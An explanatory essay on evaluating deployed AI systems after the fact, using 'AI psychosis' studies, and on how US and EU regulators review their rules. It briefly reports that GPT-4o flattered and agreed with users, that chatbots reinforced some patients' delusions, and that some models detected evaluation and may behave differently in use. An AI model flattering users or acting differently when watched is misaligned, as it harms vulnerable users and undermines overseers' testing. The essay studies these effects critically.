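# Evaluating the consequences of deployed AI systems after the fact

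## What it means to evaluate a deployed system after the fact

Ex post evaluation is the study of what a system or rule caused once it was in use, and whether those effects matched its aims. Governments have long evaluated their own regulations and aid programmes this way. The same approach suits AI systems already in use, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. An evaluator compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it.

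One such question is whether a chatbot's release harmed some of its users. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model for its chatbot ChatGPT. The model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. Over the next two years doctors and journalists described people whose delusions had grown during long chatbot conversations, and the press began calling this "AI psychosis". Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched for notes with AI-related keywords, kept those of patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and screened them by hand. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of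 28 patients. For 24 of them, the note dates from after GPT-4o's release.

About 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so a steady flow of cases would have put about 16 of the 28 in that period, rather than 24. The release is one possible explanation for the difference, but far more people also used chatbots in 2026 than in early 2023, and doctors who had read about AI psychosis had more reason to ask about chatbots and record the answer. Bergson and colleagues list this kind of distortion, ascertainment bias, among the study's limits and state that their design cannot establish causation. The notes also mention ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, so at least nine of the 24 later cases have no documented connection to OpenAI's product, let alone to a specific model.

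Clinicians' impressions conflict. The Vanderbilt team began its search after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, recalls that news coverage led him to expect a wave of such patients, which never came. Both accounts may be accurate for the clinics concerned, but neither shows how many of these patients would have become ill without a chatbot. Some probably would have, since the Vanderbilt raters thought the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered new ones in only three previously healthy patients. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, similarly concludes that published case reports can suggest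 how a chatbot might feed a delusion but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

Dividing the number of cases by the number of users does not show how many cases the release caused. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It added that such distress exists in every society, so more of it will appear in conversations as the user base grows. Evaluating the release would require knowing the share of users whom the chatbot made ill, not just the share who are ill.

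### The outcome nobody observes

Statisticians write this problem down in terms of potential outcomes. For each person, let Y(1) be the outcome with the system and Y(0) the outcome without it. Let D equal 1 for people who got the system and 0 for everyone else. The average effect on those who got it is then

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]

where E stands for the average and the vertical bar restricts it to the people with D = 1. For a ChatGPT user, Y(1) is at least in principle on record somewhere. Y(0) is on record nowhere, because the same person cannot also live through the same months without the chatbot. The evaluator has to borrow a stand-in from other people or from another time, and the estimate is only as good as the stand-in.

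"Without the system" also needs defining. Someone without GPT-4o might have used an older ChatGPT model, turned to a rival chatbot or confided in a relative. Each alternative gives a different Y(0) and so a different effect.

Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can be badly misleading. Suppose 10,000 people get a new chatbot at the start of March, and someone counts their mental health crises for the three months before and the three months after. If crises in this population always decline in spring, the count will drop even if the chatbot has no effect.

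| Crises per 10,000 people | December to February | March to May |
|---|---|---|
| People who got the chatbot | 50 | 40 |
| The same people, had they not got it | 50 | 30 |
| People who never got it | 40 | 20 |

A before-and-after comparison uses only the top row. Crises fell from 50 to 40, so the company could truthfully announce a drop of a fifth since launch. The true effect is the difference between the top two rows in spring, 40 − 30, or ten additional crises. The before-and-after change is the sum of this effect and the change that would have happened anyway: −10 = 10 + (−20). The comparison gets the sign wrong whenever the background change is larger than the effect and in the opposite direction. It can also make a harmless product look dangerous if crises are rising for an unrelated reason.

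Comparing users with non-users in the same spring gives 40 − 20, or 20 additional crises. The sign is now correct, but the estimate is twice the true effect because the people who took up the chatbot were worse off to begin with. Difference-in-differences, which subtracts the non-users' change from the users' change, gives the correct ten here because the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. We can fill in the middle row of the table only because the example is invented, and a real evaluator would have at best the other two rows.

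An average effect can also combine harm to some users with benefit to others. Ten additional crises could mean that the chatbot caused ten and prevented none, or that it caused 25 and prevented 15. A release can therefore harm some users even when its average effect is zero or favourable. To detect such harm, evaluators estimate effects separately for groups they have reason to think are vulnerable. People in a first psychotic episode would be one candidate, since they made up 17 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases.

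### How it differs from testing, monitoring and audit

Ex ante analysis forecasts the same two outcomes before a system is deployed or a rule takes effect. The OECD's *Retrospective evaluation of chemical regulations* describes such forecasts as hypotheses because they rest on unverifiable assumptions about the world without the rule. An ex post evaluation tests the hypothesis against outcomes and also looks for side effects. The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* counts both intended and unintended changes as effects. Ex post evaluation also involves a judgement about aims, since the OECD recommends that governments assess a rule's actual outcomes against its rationale and objectives.

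Pre-release testing examines what a model produces. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates first-order effects, the immediate outputs of a system, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, can show how often a model answers accurately. Finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires what the paper calls program evaluation, done with real users. Testers also work in controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, notes that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

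Testing a system on real traffic is not enough to evaluate its effects. OpenAI estimated that an update in October 2025 cut undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in actual use. The estimate covers only the chatbot's replies, and the company reported no data on whether fewer users were hospitalized.

Monitoring means measuring a system while it is in operation, often continuously. Rao and colleagues limit the term to measuring the system and the components immediately around it, leaving out societal indicators and economic trends. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, also include harm to people and society, and want governments to link records of use to records of harm. Even under this broader definition, monitoring mostly supplies data for further analysis. It can show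 that reports of delusional conversations doubled in a month, but someone still has to work out why.

A compliance audit checks whether a system meets the rules that apply to it. A chatbot could meet all of them and still deepen its users' delusions, or it could breach a reporting duty without hurting anyone. An incident investigation reconstructs how one event happened. It can uncover a mechanism that statistics would not reveal, but it doesn't show how often that mechanism operates or how many people the same system helped.

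Retrospective review is closest to ex post evaluation, and official documents often use the terms interchangeably. In a retrospective review, an agency re-examines one of its existing rules to decide whether to keep, change or repeal it. The agency may do this without measuring any effects, for example by asking firms which requirements they find burdensome. The OECD considers reviews especially useful when they both assess a rule's consequences and then reconsider whether its original objective still makes sense.

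### The system, the release and the rule

An evaluator can ask about the effects of an AI system, of the company's decision to release it, or of the public rule that governs it. Each question requires its own counterfactual, though people tend to conflate them.

Evaluating the system means comparing people's lives with the chatbot to their lives without it. Evaluating the decision to release it means comparing the release with the company's alternatives, such as waiting three months or offering the model to a small group first. Suppose the chatbot in the invented example had drawn most of its users from a rival product that was worse for them. Using it would still be more harmful than using no chatbot, but releasing it would have reduced the number of crises. Judging the decision also involves considering what the company knew at the time, because we can't tell from the outcome alone whether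 a decision was reasonable or reckless.

Evaluating a rule means comparing what companies do under it with what the same companies would have done without it. OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines in ChatGPT in 2025. A law requiring this a year later would have changed little at OpenAI, even if the hotlines did a lot of good. An evaluator who credited the law with all of the hotlines' benefit would be repeating the mistake of simply comparing before and after.

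### What carries over from the evaluation of rules

Governments have been trying to evaluate regulations after the fact for much longer than anyone has tried to evaluate chatbots, and the two problems have a similar structure. The OECD's *Reviewing the stock of regulation* treats all regulations as experiments to some extent, some of which fail. A model release is an experiment in the same loose sense. Someone forecasts the benefits and risks, a large population gets the product at about the same time, and usually nobody has set aside a comparison group. Experience with regulations shows which methods can estimate an effect under these conditions and how inaccurate forecasts tend to be. Governments have also often neglected this work, and most score poorly on it in the OECD's *Ex post evaluation*.

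AI systems differ from regulations in two ways. A regulation keeps its wording until someone amends it, normally in public, while a model can change within weeks under the same name. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5, from August and October 2025, on more than 1,000 mental health conversations. By its automated grading, 27% of the August version's responses were acceptable, compared with 92% of the October version's. Neither figure describes everyday use, because OpenAI picked the conversations to be hard. But the gap is wide enough that "the effect of GPT-5 on its users" in autumn 2025 is the effect of at least two systems.

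The other difference is access to data. Regulators can often use public statistics or require records from the firms they regulate, but private companies hold the records of who used an AI system and for what. Sometimes one company has all of them, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, because it builds the models, runs them and offers the application. In other cases the records are split among several companies. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, a French company's model that runs on Microsoft's servers and reaches people through other firms' applications. When anyone can download a model and run it privately, there may be no central record of its use.

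*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) partly disputes this pessimism. Its authors have spent ten years auditing deployed systems from the outside, using outcome data, crowdsourced evidence and experiments, and they regard the AI "black box" as largely a myth. They think what matters is what happened to the people a system scored, flagged or advised. That seems right for a system that decides welfare claims, where the claimants and decisions are identifiable. It is less convincing for a general chatbot, because even an outsider with excellent hospital records does not know which patients used the chatbot, or how much.

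### How little is public

The fullest accounts of what AI companies disclose about effects after release come from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. These accounts cover foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025), Pratt and Tanjaya examined four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on societal impact, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They found that companies collected some of this information but generally did not share it, even in aggregate. They attributed this partly to incentives, since disclosure can expose trade secrets or invite lawsuits, and partly to a lack of agreement on who should report what. A separate Partnership on AI commentary, *Tech industry leaders can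 shape responsible AI beyond model deployment*, observed that knowledge of harms came mainly from ad hoc investigative journalism.

A year later, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covered 13 companies and drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It found that the leading companies had made significant progress in publishing how people use their models, and that the public had more information than ever on usage and possible effects on jobs. But the prevalence of harms, serious incidents and broader effects on society remained unknown. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material that users generate or upload, but people outside the companies cannot tell how common other kinds of misuse are. The leading companies had made moderate progress on incident reporting, and the others had made little.

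By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that transparency around foundation models declined in 2025 after a year of improvement. The two findings are compatible because a few companies can publish detailed usage studies while the field as a whole discloses less.

More disclosure would help, but most of what Partnership on AI asks for, including usage statistics, incident reports and user feedback, describes people who had the system and so informs only the Y(1) side of the formula. Pratt and Tanjaya themselves accept that it may not be possible to attribute a societal impact to a specific model, and suggest following indicators to spot emerging patterns instead.

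### Recurring problems of attribution

Attribution means establishing how much of an observed change one particular system caused. With AI systems, the same difficulties come up again and again:

- Many causes act at once. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose psychosis was substance-induced and whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. A single history like this offers no way to divide the harm between the substance and the chatbot.
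- People use several AI products together, and may not know which model is behind each. The language-learning application Duolingo Max, for instance, has run on GPT-4, so a person who reports never having used an OpenAI product may be mistaken.
- Models change without the user noticing. Besides updating models under an unchanged name, OpenAI has rerouted sensitive conversations that began with one model to another that it considered safer, so that even a user who remembers choosing GPT-4o may have received some answers from a different model.
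- Effects can arrive late. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users drifting into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and changes in skills or employment may take years to appear. A study that stops after a month will miss them.
- Effects spread to people who never use the system. When recruiters screen CVs with AI, the applicants bear the consequences whether or not they have ever opened a chatbot. This also spoils non-users as a stand-in for Y(0), because a comparison between users and non-users leaves out whatever the system did to both.

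## How often agencies review their own rules, and why so seldom

Regulators face many of these attribution problems too, even though they have better access to records and their rules change more slowly than AI models. For decades, presidents or parliaments in several countries have told them to review the effects of their rules. They conduct reviews fairly often, but few of these measure what a rule caused.

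The OECD's survey, the widest, scores its member countries from 0 to 4 on how they evaluate laws already in force. For primary laws, which parliaments pass, the average was 1.34 in 2024, up from 0.89 in 2014. Only nine of the 38 countries scored 2 or more, as did the European Union. For the regulations that ministries and agencies issue under those laws, the average was 1.33. The score adds up four components worth up to one point each, and on primary laws countries averaged 0.36 for methodology, 0.36 for systematic adoption, 0.37 for transparency and 0.25 for oversight and quality control.

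Systematic adoption improved least over the decade, by 0.06 points, about half the gain in each of the other components. The number of countries that give officials guidance on how to evaluate rose from 10 to 26, so governments have evidently been more willing to explain evaluation than to require it. In 2024, seven of the 38 countries required periodic evaluation of all primary laws, and another four required it for all major ones. Thirteen required it for some laws, and 14 had no requirement. The OECD warns that without a systematic approach, laws may be chosen for evaluation because of political priorities or a regulatory failure.

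A country can have sound requirements for reviews and still produce weak ones. Auditors in the United States and the European Union have read reviews to find out what they contain.

### The American orders and section 610

US presidents have ordered agencies to re-examine their rules since 1978, when Jimmy Carter told them to do so periodically. Carter's order listed criteria for choosing rules, including the continued need for a rule and the complaints it had drawn. Congress put nearly the same list into section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. Section 610 applies to rules with a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities. Within ten years of issuing such a rule, the agency must decide whether to keep, amend or repeal it. It has to consider five factors:

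- whether there is still a need for the rule
- what complaints and comments the public has made
- how complex the rule is
- how far it overlaps or conflicts with other rules
- how long ago the agency last evaluated it, or how much technology and economic conditions have changed since.

An agency can address all five without measuring a single outcome.

Later presidents issued their own instructions. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order added the principle that a rule's benefits should outweigh its costs. In 1992 George H. W. Bush froze new regulations for 90 days while agencies searched for unnecessary burdens in the old ones. Under Bill Clinton, agencies proposed to eliminate 16,000 pages of regulations, and George W. Bush's administration asked the public to nominate rules for reform. In *Learning from Experience*, an assessment for a federal body that advises on government procedure, Aldy (2014)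 found it hard to avoid concluding that politics had motivated these campaigns. The 1992 review came in an election year, for example, and Clinton's main effort came in the first year of a Republican Congress.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed nine agencies for *Reexamining Regulations* (2007). These agencies had issued almost 60% of all final federal rules from 2001 to 2006. GAO also interviewed officials and outsiders and closely read a small sample of completed reviews. The agencies reported more than 1,300 reviews for the period. That number is hard to interpret because one review covered a single rule on rear-view mirrors and another covered 131 regulations. It is also probably too low, because agencies often kept no record of informal reviews.

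Officials told GAO that they sometimes reviewed rules to check the original estimates of costs and benefits, but GAO could find only two reviews with that focus. In the reports it read, agencies more often examined how well they were implementing a rule than whether the rule was achieving its goal. The Labor Department, for instance, assessed "effectiveness" partly by asking whether a rule was too complex or conflicted with others, and did no conventional comparison of benefits and costs. In one section 610 review, an agency invited public comments and concluded that the rule needed no changes because it received none.

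Reviews required by law or presidential order mostly ended in no change. This could mean that the rules were working, that the agency had already fixed them, or that it had barely examined them. The Agricultural Marketing Service, which regulates the marketing of farm products, completed 11 section 610 reviews and changed nothing. For nine of them, it explained that it had already amended the regulations "numerous times" before the ten-year review. The Small Business Administration, by contrast, told GAO that it did no further analysis in a section 610 review if nobody commented.

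Even a simple review can show that a rule has failed completely. The workplace safety agency OSHA reviewed a 1988 standard that allowed factories to use a sensor system on mechanical presses. The standard required an approved outside body to validate each system, but no organization had ever applied for approval, so companies were not using the system at all. OSHA could discover this without a control group, though it would have needed one to estimate how many injuries a working standard prevented.

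### What the Obama reviews produced

In January 2011 Barack Obama ordered agencies to draw up plans for reviewing their significant rules, and later orders made them report on progress twice a year. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014) covers 22 executive agencies, which planned more than 650 reviews. By the end of August 2013 they had completed 246 and acted on the results. More than 90% of those reviews led an agency to revise, clarify or eliminate regulatory text.

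That rate is remarkably high compared with the mandated reviews that changed nothing, mostly because of which rules the agencies chose. They had less than three months to write a plan, so they had reason to list amendments that were easy or already under way. Aldy examined the first few items on eight departments' lists and found 25 that had become final rules. Only 14 of the 25 mentioned the retrospective review in their text, which suggests some would have happened without it.

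The evidence on effects is thinner. Agencies quantified the expected savings in 38 of the 246 cases. The health department, for example, expected to save hospitals and other health care providers more than $5 billion over five years by simplifying its requirements. This figure, too, was estimated in advance and does not measure what the old rule had cost or achieved. GAO did not check the accuracy of the agencies' descriptions of outcomes. Aldy found that most of the progress reports contained no formal retrospective analysis of benefits, costs or effectiveness.

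Aldy also checked whether new rules were easier to evaluate than old ones. He reviewed the major rules in the White House's 2013 and 2014 reports to Congress. Major rules are typically those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. He separately counted transfer rules, which mainly move money between groups, as when the government sets payment rates for hospitals.

| Major rules | Number | Resulted from the Obama reviews | Included a plan for later review |
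|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agencies, excluding transfer rules | 49 | 5 | 0 |
| Transfer rules | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Independent regulatory agencies | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 134 | 8 | 0 |

Only eight of the 134 rules came out of the Obama reviews, partly because large rules take years to write. The absence of plans is harder to excuse, because in April 2011 the White House budget office had told agencies to design future regulations so that their consequences would be easier to evaluate.

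### Cutting burdens and measuring effects

Most of these campaigns aimed to reduce what regulation costs businesses. That is a legitimate aim, and an agency can often pursue it without a causal study. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted milk containers from its spill-prevention rule because the Agriculture Department already regulated them. The EPA didn't need to estimate a counterfactual to see that overlap, although Aldy notes that at least one scholar doubted the claimed savings of about $150 million a year.

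Reviewing only the burdens of rules can lead an agency to repeal the wrong ones. Aldy imagines one rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits worth $10 billion, and another that costs $10 million and brings benefits worth $1 million. An agency looking only at burdens would repeal the first rule, saving $100 million but forfeiting $10 billion in benefits. Repealing the second would leave the public $9 million better off. The agency therefore has to know the benefits too, which are often harder to measure than the costs.

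The current Trump administration has made cutting regulatory costs an explicit target. Donald Trump required two repeals for each new rule in 2017, and Joe Biden revoked that order in 2021. Early in his second term, Trump raised the ratio to ten to one and required the total added cost of new regulations to be well below zero. Agencies then reported savings of $211.8 billion. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) examines whether this figure reflects real deregulation or housekeeping. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that tracks federal rules, later put the total cost reductions under the order at $1.2 trillion in its *Week in Regulation* (2026). In July 2026 the administration published a plan aimed at 702 rules, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*).

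Requiring an agency to offset each new rule gives it a reason to search through its old ones, which section 610 never did. But if only costs count, the agency will look for expensive rules, whether or not they work. Aldy made this objection in 2014 to a milder proposal, under which agencies would have offset the cost of each new rule by repealing old ones. If an existing rule and a proposed one would both do more good than harm, the public is best off with both, but a cost offset forces the agency to give one up. At ten to one, it may have to give up more. Even if the projected savings prove accurate, they won't show whether the public gained from the repeals, because they don't measure what the 702 rules had been achieving.

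### Review clauses in the European Union

The European Union relies more on review clauses, provisions in a law that require an evaluation or report by a set date. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, the European Court of Auditors (2018) examined 133 reviews due between 2013 and 2016 from four European Commission departments, which deal with the environment, industry, home affairs and health. Only 49 were evaluations in the Commission's sense, which includes judging whether a law had been effective. The other 84 were different kinds of report, for example on how member states were applying a law, although 40 of the 84 contained some evaluation.

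Of 34 EU laws adopted between July 2014 and the end of 2016, 32 had a clause calling for the Commission to review the law. Many of these clauses were so loosely worded that it was unclear what the Commission had to produce. A law might call for a "review", a "report on the results of the application" or an "evaluation of the implementation", and the EU's institutions had no agreed definitions of these terms.

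Of 85 reviews whose timing the auditors could assess, 69 were late. The average delay across the sample was just over a year, and the Commission rarely explained why. One reason for the delays is that lawmakers often set review dates without considering what evidence will exist by then. Commission guidance from 2017 advises waiting for at least three full years of data before an evaluation, yet one law in the sample required an evaluation three years after it first applied, which leaves no time to analyse the third year. Waiting that long would be awkward for AI, since a company may have replaced a model several times by then.

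Waiting helps only if somebody is collecting data in the meantime. The auditors checked 102 laws for monitoring clauses, which oblige member states to gather and supply information, and found that 29 had none. Newer laws were hardly better, as nine of 34 had no such clause. Two thirds of the 80 completed reviews acknowledged limitations in their data. Evaluators can sometimes work around missing data. For example, nobody had assessed the expected impact of the EU's directive on environmental noise beforehand, so its evaluators used the first round of noise maps as their baseline. They also recalculated costs and benefits under different assumptions about how much of the change the directive had caused.

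Completed reviews may go unused. The auditors searched committee agendas and minutes for reactions to 77 reports within six months of publication. They found 17 in the European Parliament and 27 in the Council, where national governments meet. The auditors acknowledge that lawmakers may have used other reports later or less formally, so these counts may understate the reviews' influence.

In November 2013 the Commission published a review of vehicle approval rules which acknowledged that the official emissions test might not represent real driving, so cars could exceed the legal limits on the road. The Commission's impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions law, published two months later, took no account of this finding. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize the test and run cleaner during it. The review had not detected the fraud, and a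 better test would have come too late for cars already sold. But the people preparing the new law could have read about the test's weakness almost two years before the scandal.

### Why agencies hold back

Officials mostly blame a shortage of staff and time. All nine agencies in GAO's 2007 report called this the most critical barrier, and several said reviews were the first thing they cut when budgets fell short. After a series of mining accidents in 2006, Congress passed a new mine safety law. The mine safety agency then stopped looking for a contractor to help it prioritize its reviews, so that it could write the new rules. When GAO spoke with nine agencies for its 2014 report, competing demands on staff came up again as one of the two most common barriers.

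Lack of time explains why agencies do fewer reviews than they plan. It is a weaker explanation for what the reviews contain, because agencies found time for 1,300 of them and spent almost none of it checking their forecasts. Outsiders told GAO that they would rather see agencies examine two to five important rules properly each year than many rules cursorily. Few agencies tracked what their reviews cost, so no one could say how much a proper review costs.

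There is stronger evidence for the other common barrier, missing data. Most of the agencies in the 2007 report said they lacked baseline data for rules they had issued many years earlier, so they could not measure the rules' true effects. Aldy describes how EPA economists tried to work out what five major regulations had actually cost. Public data were insufficient for four of them, and the economists had to turn to industry experts. Collecting new data can also be slow, because a federal agency that wants to survey firms first needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. EPA's water office complained that the approval process took longer than its annual review schedule allowed.

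Agencies with good data do seem to evaluate more. Safety regulators told GAO that death certificates and hospital records of injuries had made their reviews much easier. Randall Lutter, whose work Aldy cites, found much better retrospective reviews at the federal car safety agency, which routinely collects relevant data, than at EPA. Data may not explain the whole difference, since the agencies differ in other ways and car crashes are easier to count than illnesses caused by pollution, but the finding fits what officials say. The shortage of data is partly the agencies' own doing, because a baseline has to be collected before a rule takes effect, just as a company has to collect one before it releases a chatbot.

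A less flattering explanation is that agencies gain nothing from discovering their own mistakes. According to Aldy, regulators may have a vested interest in existing rules, see a revision as an admission of error, and fear criticism of their past work. The evidence for this is only indirect. Agencies amend their rules often, so they are evidently willing to admit that a rule needs changing, but simplifying a form is less embarrassing than announcing that a rule didn't save the lives it was supposed to.

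The missing evaluation plans are the most suggestive evidence here. Writing a plan takes much less work than carrying out a study, and the agency writes it while it can still arrange to collect data. Lack of staff and old data therefore can't fully explain why none of the 134 major rules had a plan. Reluctance could explain it, and so could a lack of enforcement, since all 134 rules went ahead anyway. The available evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

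Fear of repeal is a plausible explanation for a similar reason. Presidents have usually ordered reviews on the assumption that regulation was excessive, and some regulators think the analysis they must do is biased against regulating. An official who expects a review to be used against a rule has little reason to volunteer one. The orders of 2025 and 2026 must have strengthened that expectation. But an agency with solid evidence that a rule works can defend it better, so the same fear could also be a reason to evaluate.

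There is much less evidence that fear of lawsuits holds agencies back, and for now this explanation is a guess. Litigation was not among the barriers that officials most often mentioned to GAO, though they may have preferred not to mention it. The explanation is plausible because opponents of a rule could quote an unfavourable evaluation in court, and amending a rule exposes the agency to a new legal challenge.

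Overlapping mandates waste effort. Some laws require a review every two or three years and others every ten, often covering the same rules and similar questions. EPA and the Federal Communications Commission said their short cycles left too little time to gather data or observe new effects before the next review began. The Transportation Department could not tell whether the ten years under section 610 ran from a rule's creation or from its last amendment, so it decided to review everything. GAO suggested in 2007 that Congress let a few agencies try satisfying several mandates with one review, but Congress had not acted by August 2013, according to GAO's follow-up. Merging the mandates would free up some staff time, but section 610 and similar provisions would still not require agencies to measure outcomes.

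Agencies also dispute that they neglect old rules. They say they revise rules continually as technology changes and firms send in petitions, so there is little left to fix by the time a scheduled review arrives. EPA's figures support this. Of 64 changes to existing rules that it listed in December 2006, it attributed 63 to its own discretion and one to a mandated review. Officials add that a finding of no change can usefully confirm that a rule works, and the Transportation Department warned that arbitrary schedules might delay more important work.

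This is a good defence of how agencies maintain their rules, but it doesn't show that they know what the rules achieve. Petitions are a better guide to costs than to benefits. A manufacturer knows what a machine guard costs and has a reason to complain, but a worker whose finger was saved by the guard doesn't know it and has nothing to report. An agency that waits for complaints will hear about burdensome rules much sooner than about ineffective ones.

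### Making rules expire

One response is to give rules an automatic expiry date, or sunset, so that a rule lapses unless the agency reviews it and decides to keep it. In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, the US health department issued a rule that would have applied this to most of its regulations. They would expire after ten years, with extra time for older ones, unless the department had carried out the kind of review that section 610 requires. Opponents sued. The department, by then under Biden, postponed the rule and withdrew it in May 2022. The rule never took effect, so it offers no evidence on whether the threat of expiry improves reviews.

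Trump revived the idea for energy in April 2025, when he ordered ten agencies and subagencies to insert expiry dates into certain energy regulations, as far as existing law allows (White House, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*). The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America's Energy Regulations* (2025), sets the expiry at one year, and no later than September 30, 2026. Agencies may extend a rule only after inviting public input (Jones Day, *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act*, 2025).

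Agencies moved at different speeds. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued its rule in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled "Zero-Based Budgeting To Unleash American Energy"*. The rule set expiry dates one year after it took effect and let the public comment on costs and benefits. In 2026, after the executive order's September 2025 deadline, the Energy Department published a rule and an accompanying proposal to attach sunset clauses, American Action Forum reports.

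An expiry date discourages agencies from putting off reviews, since they must act to keep a rule. But a one-year limit makes it hard to do the review well. The Commission's guidance calls for three years of data on a single law, and the nine agencies in GAO's 2007 report averaged about 24 reviews a year each, many of them slight. An agency that has to justify a large share of its regulations within a year will probably rely on whatever comments arrive, as agencies have done under section 610.

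A rule with an expiry date also lapses whether its review found it useless or was never finished. If it lapses across the whole country on one day, evaluators can't learn much from its disappearance either, because they have only a before-and-after comparison with no control group.

Aldy suggests a version more closely tied to evidence, in which a rule would expire unless a retrospective analysis supported it. This would give agencies a strong incentive to collect data. It would suit rules with frequent, measurable effects, such as limits on a common pollutant. But it would be risky for rules meant to prevent rare disasters, because a few years without one prove very little either way, and the rule would lapse for lack of evidence.

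In 2013, by contrast, the National Marine Fisheries Service removed the expiry date from the ship speed limits that protect North Atlantic right whales from collisions. It promised to review the limits' benefits and costs within five years. It did not explain in any detail how it would do so, but the limits continued to protect the whales in the meantime.

### Writing the evaluation into the rule

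An agency can instead plan the evaluation when it writes the rule. Aldy recommends that the agency state in measurable terms what results it expects, which data it will collect, which assumptions its forecast depends on, and when it will reassess the rule. Where possible, it should also choose a method that can separate the rule's effect from other changes. For example, it might let some states try a different approach, to provide the comparison group that a uniform national rule lacks. Specialists in statistics and programme evaluation could help design the study, and officials who did not write the rule could carry it out.

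This deals with the data problem at the only time when anyone can fully solve it. It should also save money, since continuous tracking tends to be cheaper than reconstructing the past. And it makes honesty a little easier, because an agency that has named its measure of success in advance can't quietly switch to a more flattering one later.

Agencies have mostly ignored the advice. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* (2015) looked at 22 high-priority rules that agencies proposed in 2014. None had a plan for review, and only 36% included quantitative measures that could show whether the rule had succeeded. Agencies were good at describing the problem they wanted to solve, but worst at setting a date for checking the results and at explaining how the required standards would lead to the promised outcome.

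The White House's 2011 instruction had thus changed very little three years later. GAO nevertheless lists its own recommendation as implemented, because the budget office had issued the guidance. A firmer approach would be to require the evaluation in the rule's legal text, as Aldy proposes for the most economically significant rules. Unlike a plan in the preamble, which only describes what the agency intends to do, a duty in the text binds the agency until it formally amends the rule. The duty would still need funding, because agencies readily cut reviews when money is short.

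The cost of reviews would be manageable if agencies concentrated on their largest rules. Aldy suggests a quick check for most regulations and a detailed study of perhaps two or three that exceed a set economic threshold. An agency that completed three detailed studies in a year would have tested more forecasts than GAO could find tested across nine agencies in six years.

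## What measured results show about regulators' forecasts

Regulators' forecasts of what a rule would cost or achieve have usually been far from the measured results. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarizes nine case studies of US environmental rules, which contain 34 comparisons of a forecast with a measured outcome. Only six of the 34 forecasts came within about 25% of the outcome, which was Morgenstern's threshold for calling a forecast accurate.

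Ten of the 12 cost forecasts were too high and two were too low. Of the 22 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness, ten were too high, six too low and six accurate. Morgenstern sees a slight tendency to overestimate both, but considers the cases too few and too varied for statistical conclusions.

| Rule or programme | Cost forecasts | Benefit forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Acid rain permit trading | Too low | Too high |
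| Renewable fuel standard | Too low | Not compared |
| Protected habitat for endangered species | Too high | Not compared |
| Efficiency standards for five appliances | Too high for all five | Too low for all five |
| Loans for sewage treatment in four states | Too high in all four | Accurate in all four |
| Toxic industrial pollution, several rules | Not compared | 8 too high, 1 too low, 2 accurate |
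| Salmonella in eggs | Not compared | Too high |

The evidence on costs is thinner than these counts suggest, because nine of the ten overestimates come from two studies. If each study counts once, cost forecasts were too high in three and too low in two. The appliance study compared actual prices with the Energy Department's forecasts without separating the effect of the standards from that of other technical progress. It also relied heavily on laboratory ratings for quality, which may have missed problems in everyday use, such as the mould for which owners of front-loading washing machines later won compensation.

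Overestimates of costs and benefits did not cancel out in these cases. Where researchers measured both the costs and the benefits of a rule, they never found both forecasts too high. The balance of benefits and costs was better than expected for the appliance standards and worse than expected for acid rain trading, at least in 2002, the only year studied. Trading had moved pollution from the west of the country to the more densely populated east, which added several billion dollars to that year's health damage.

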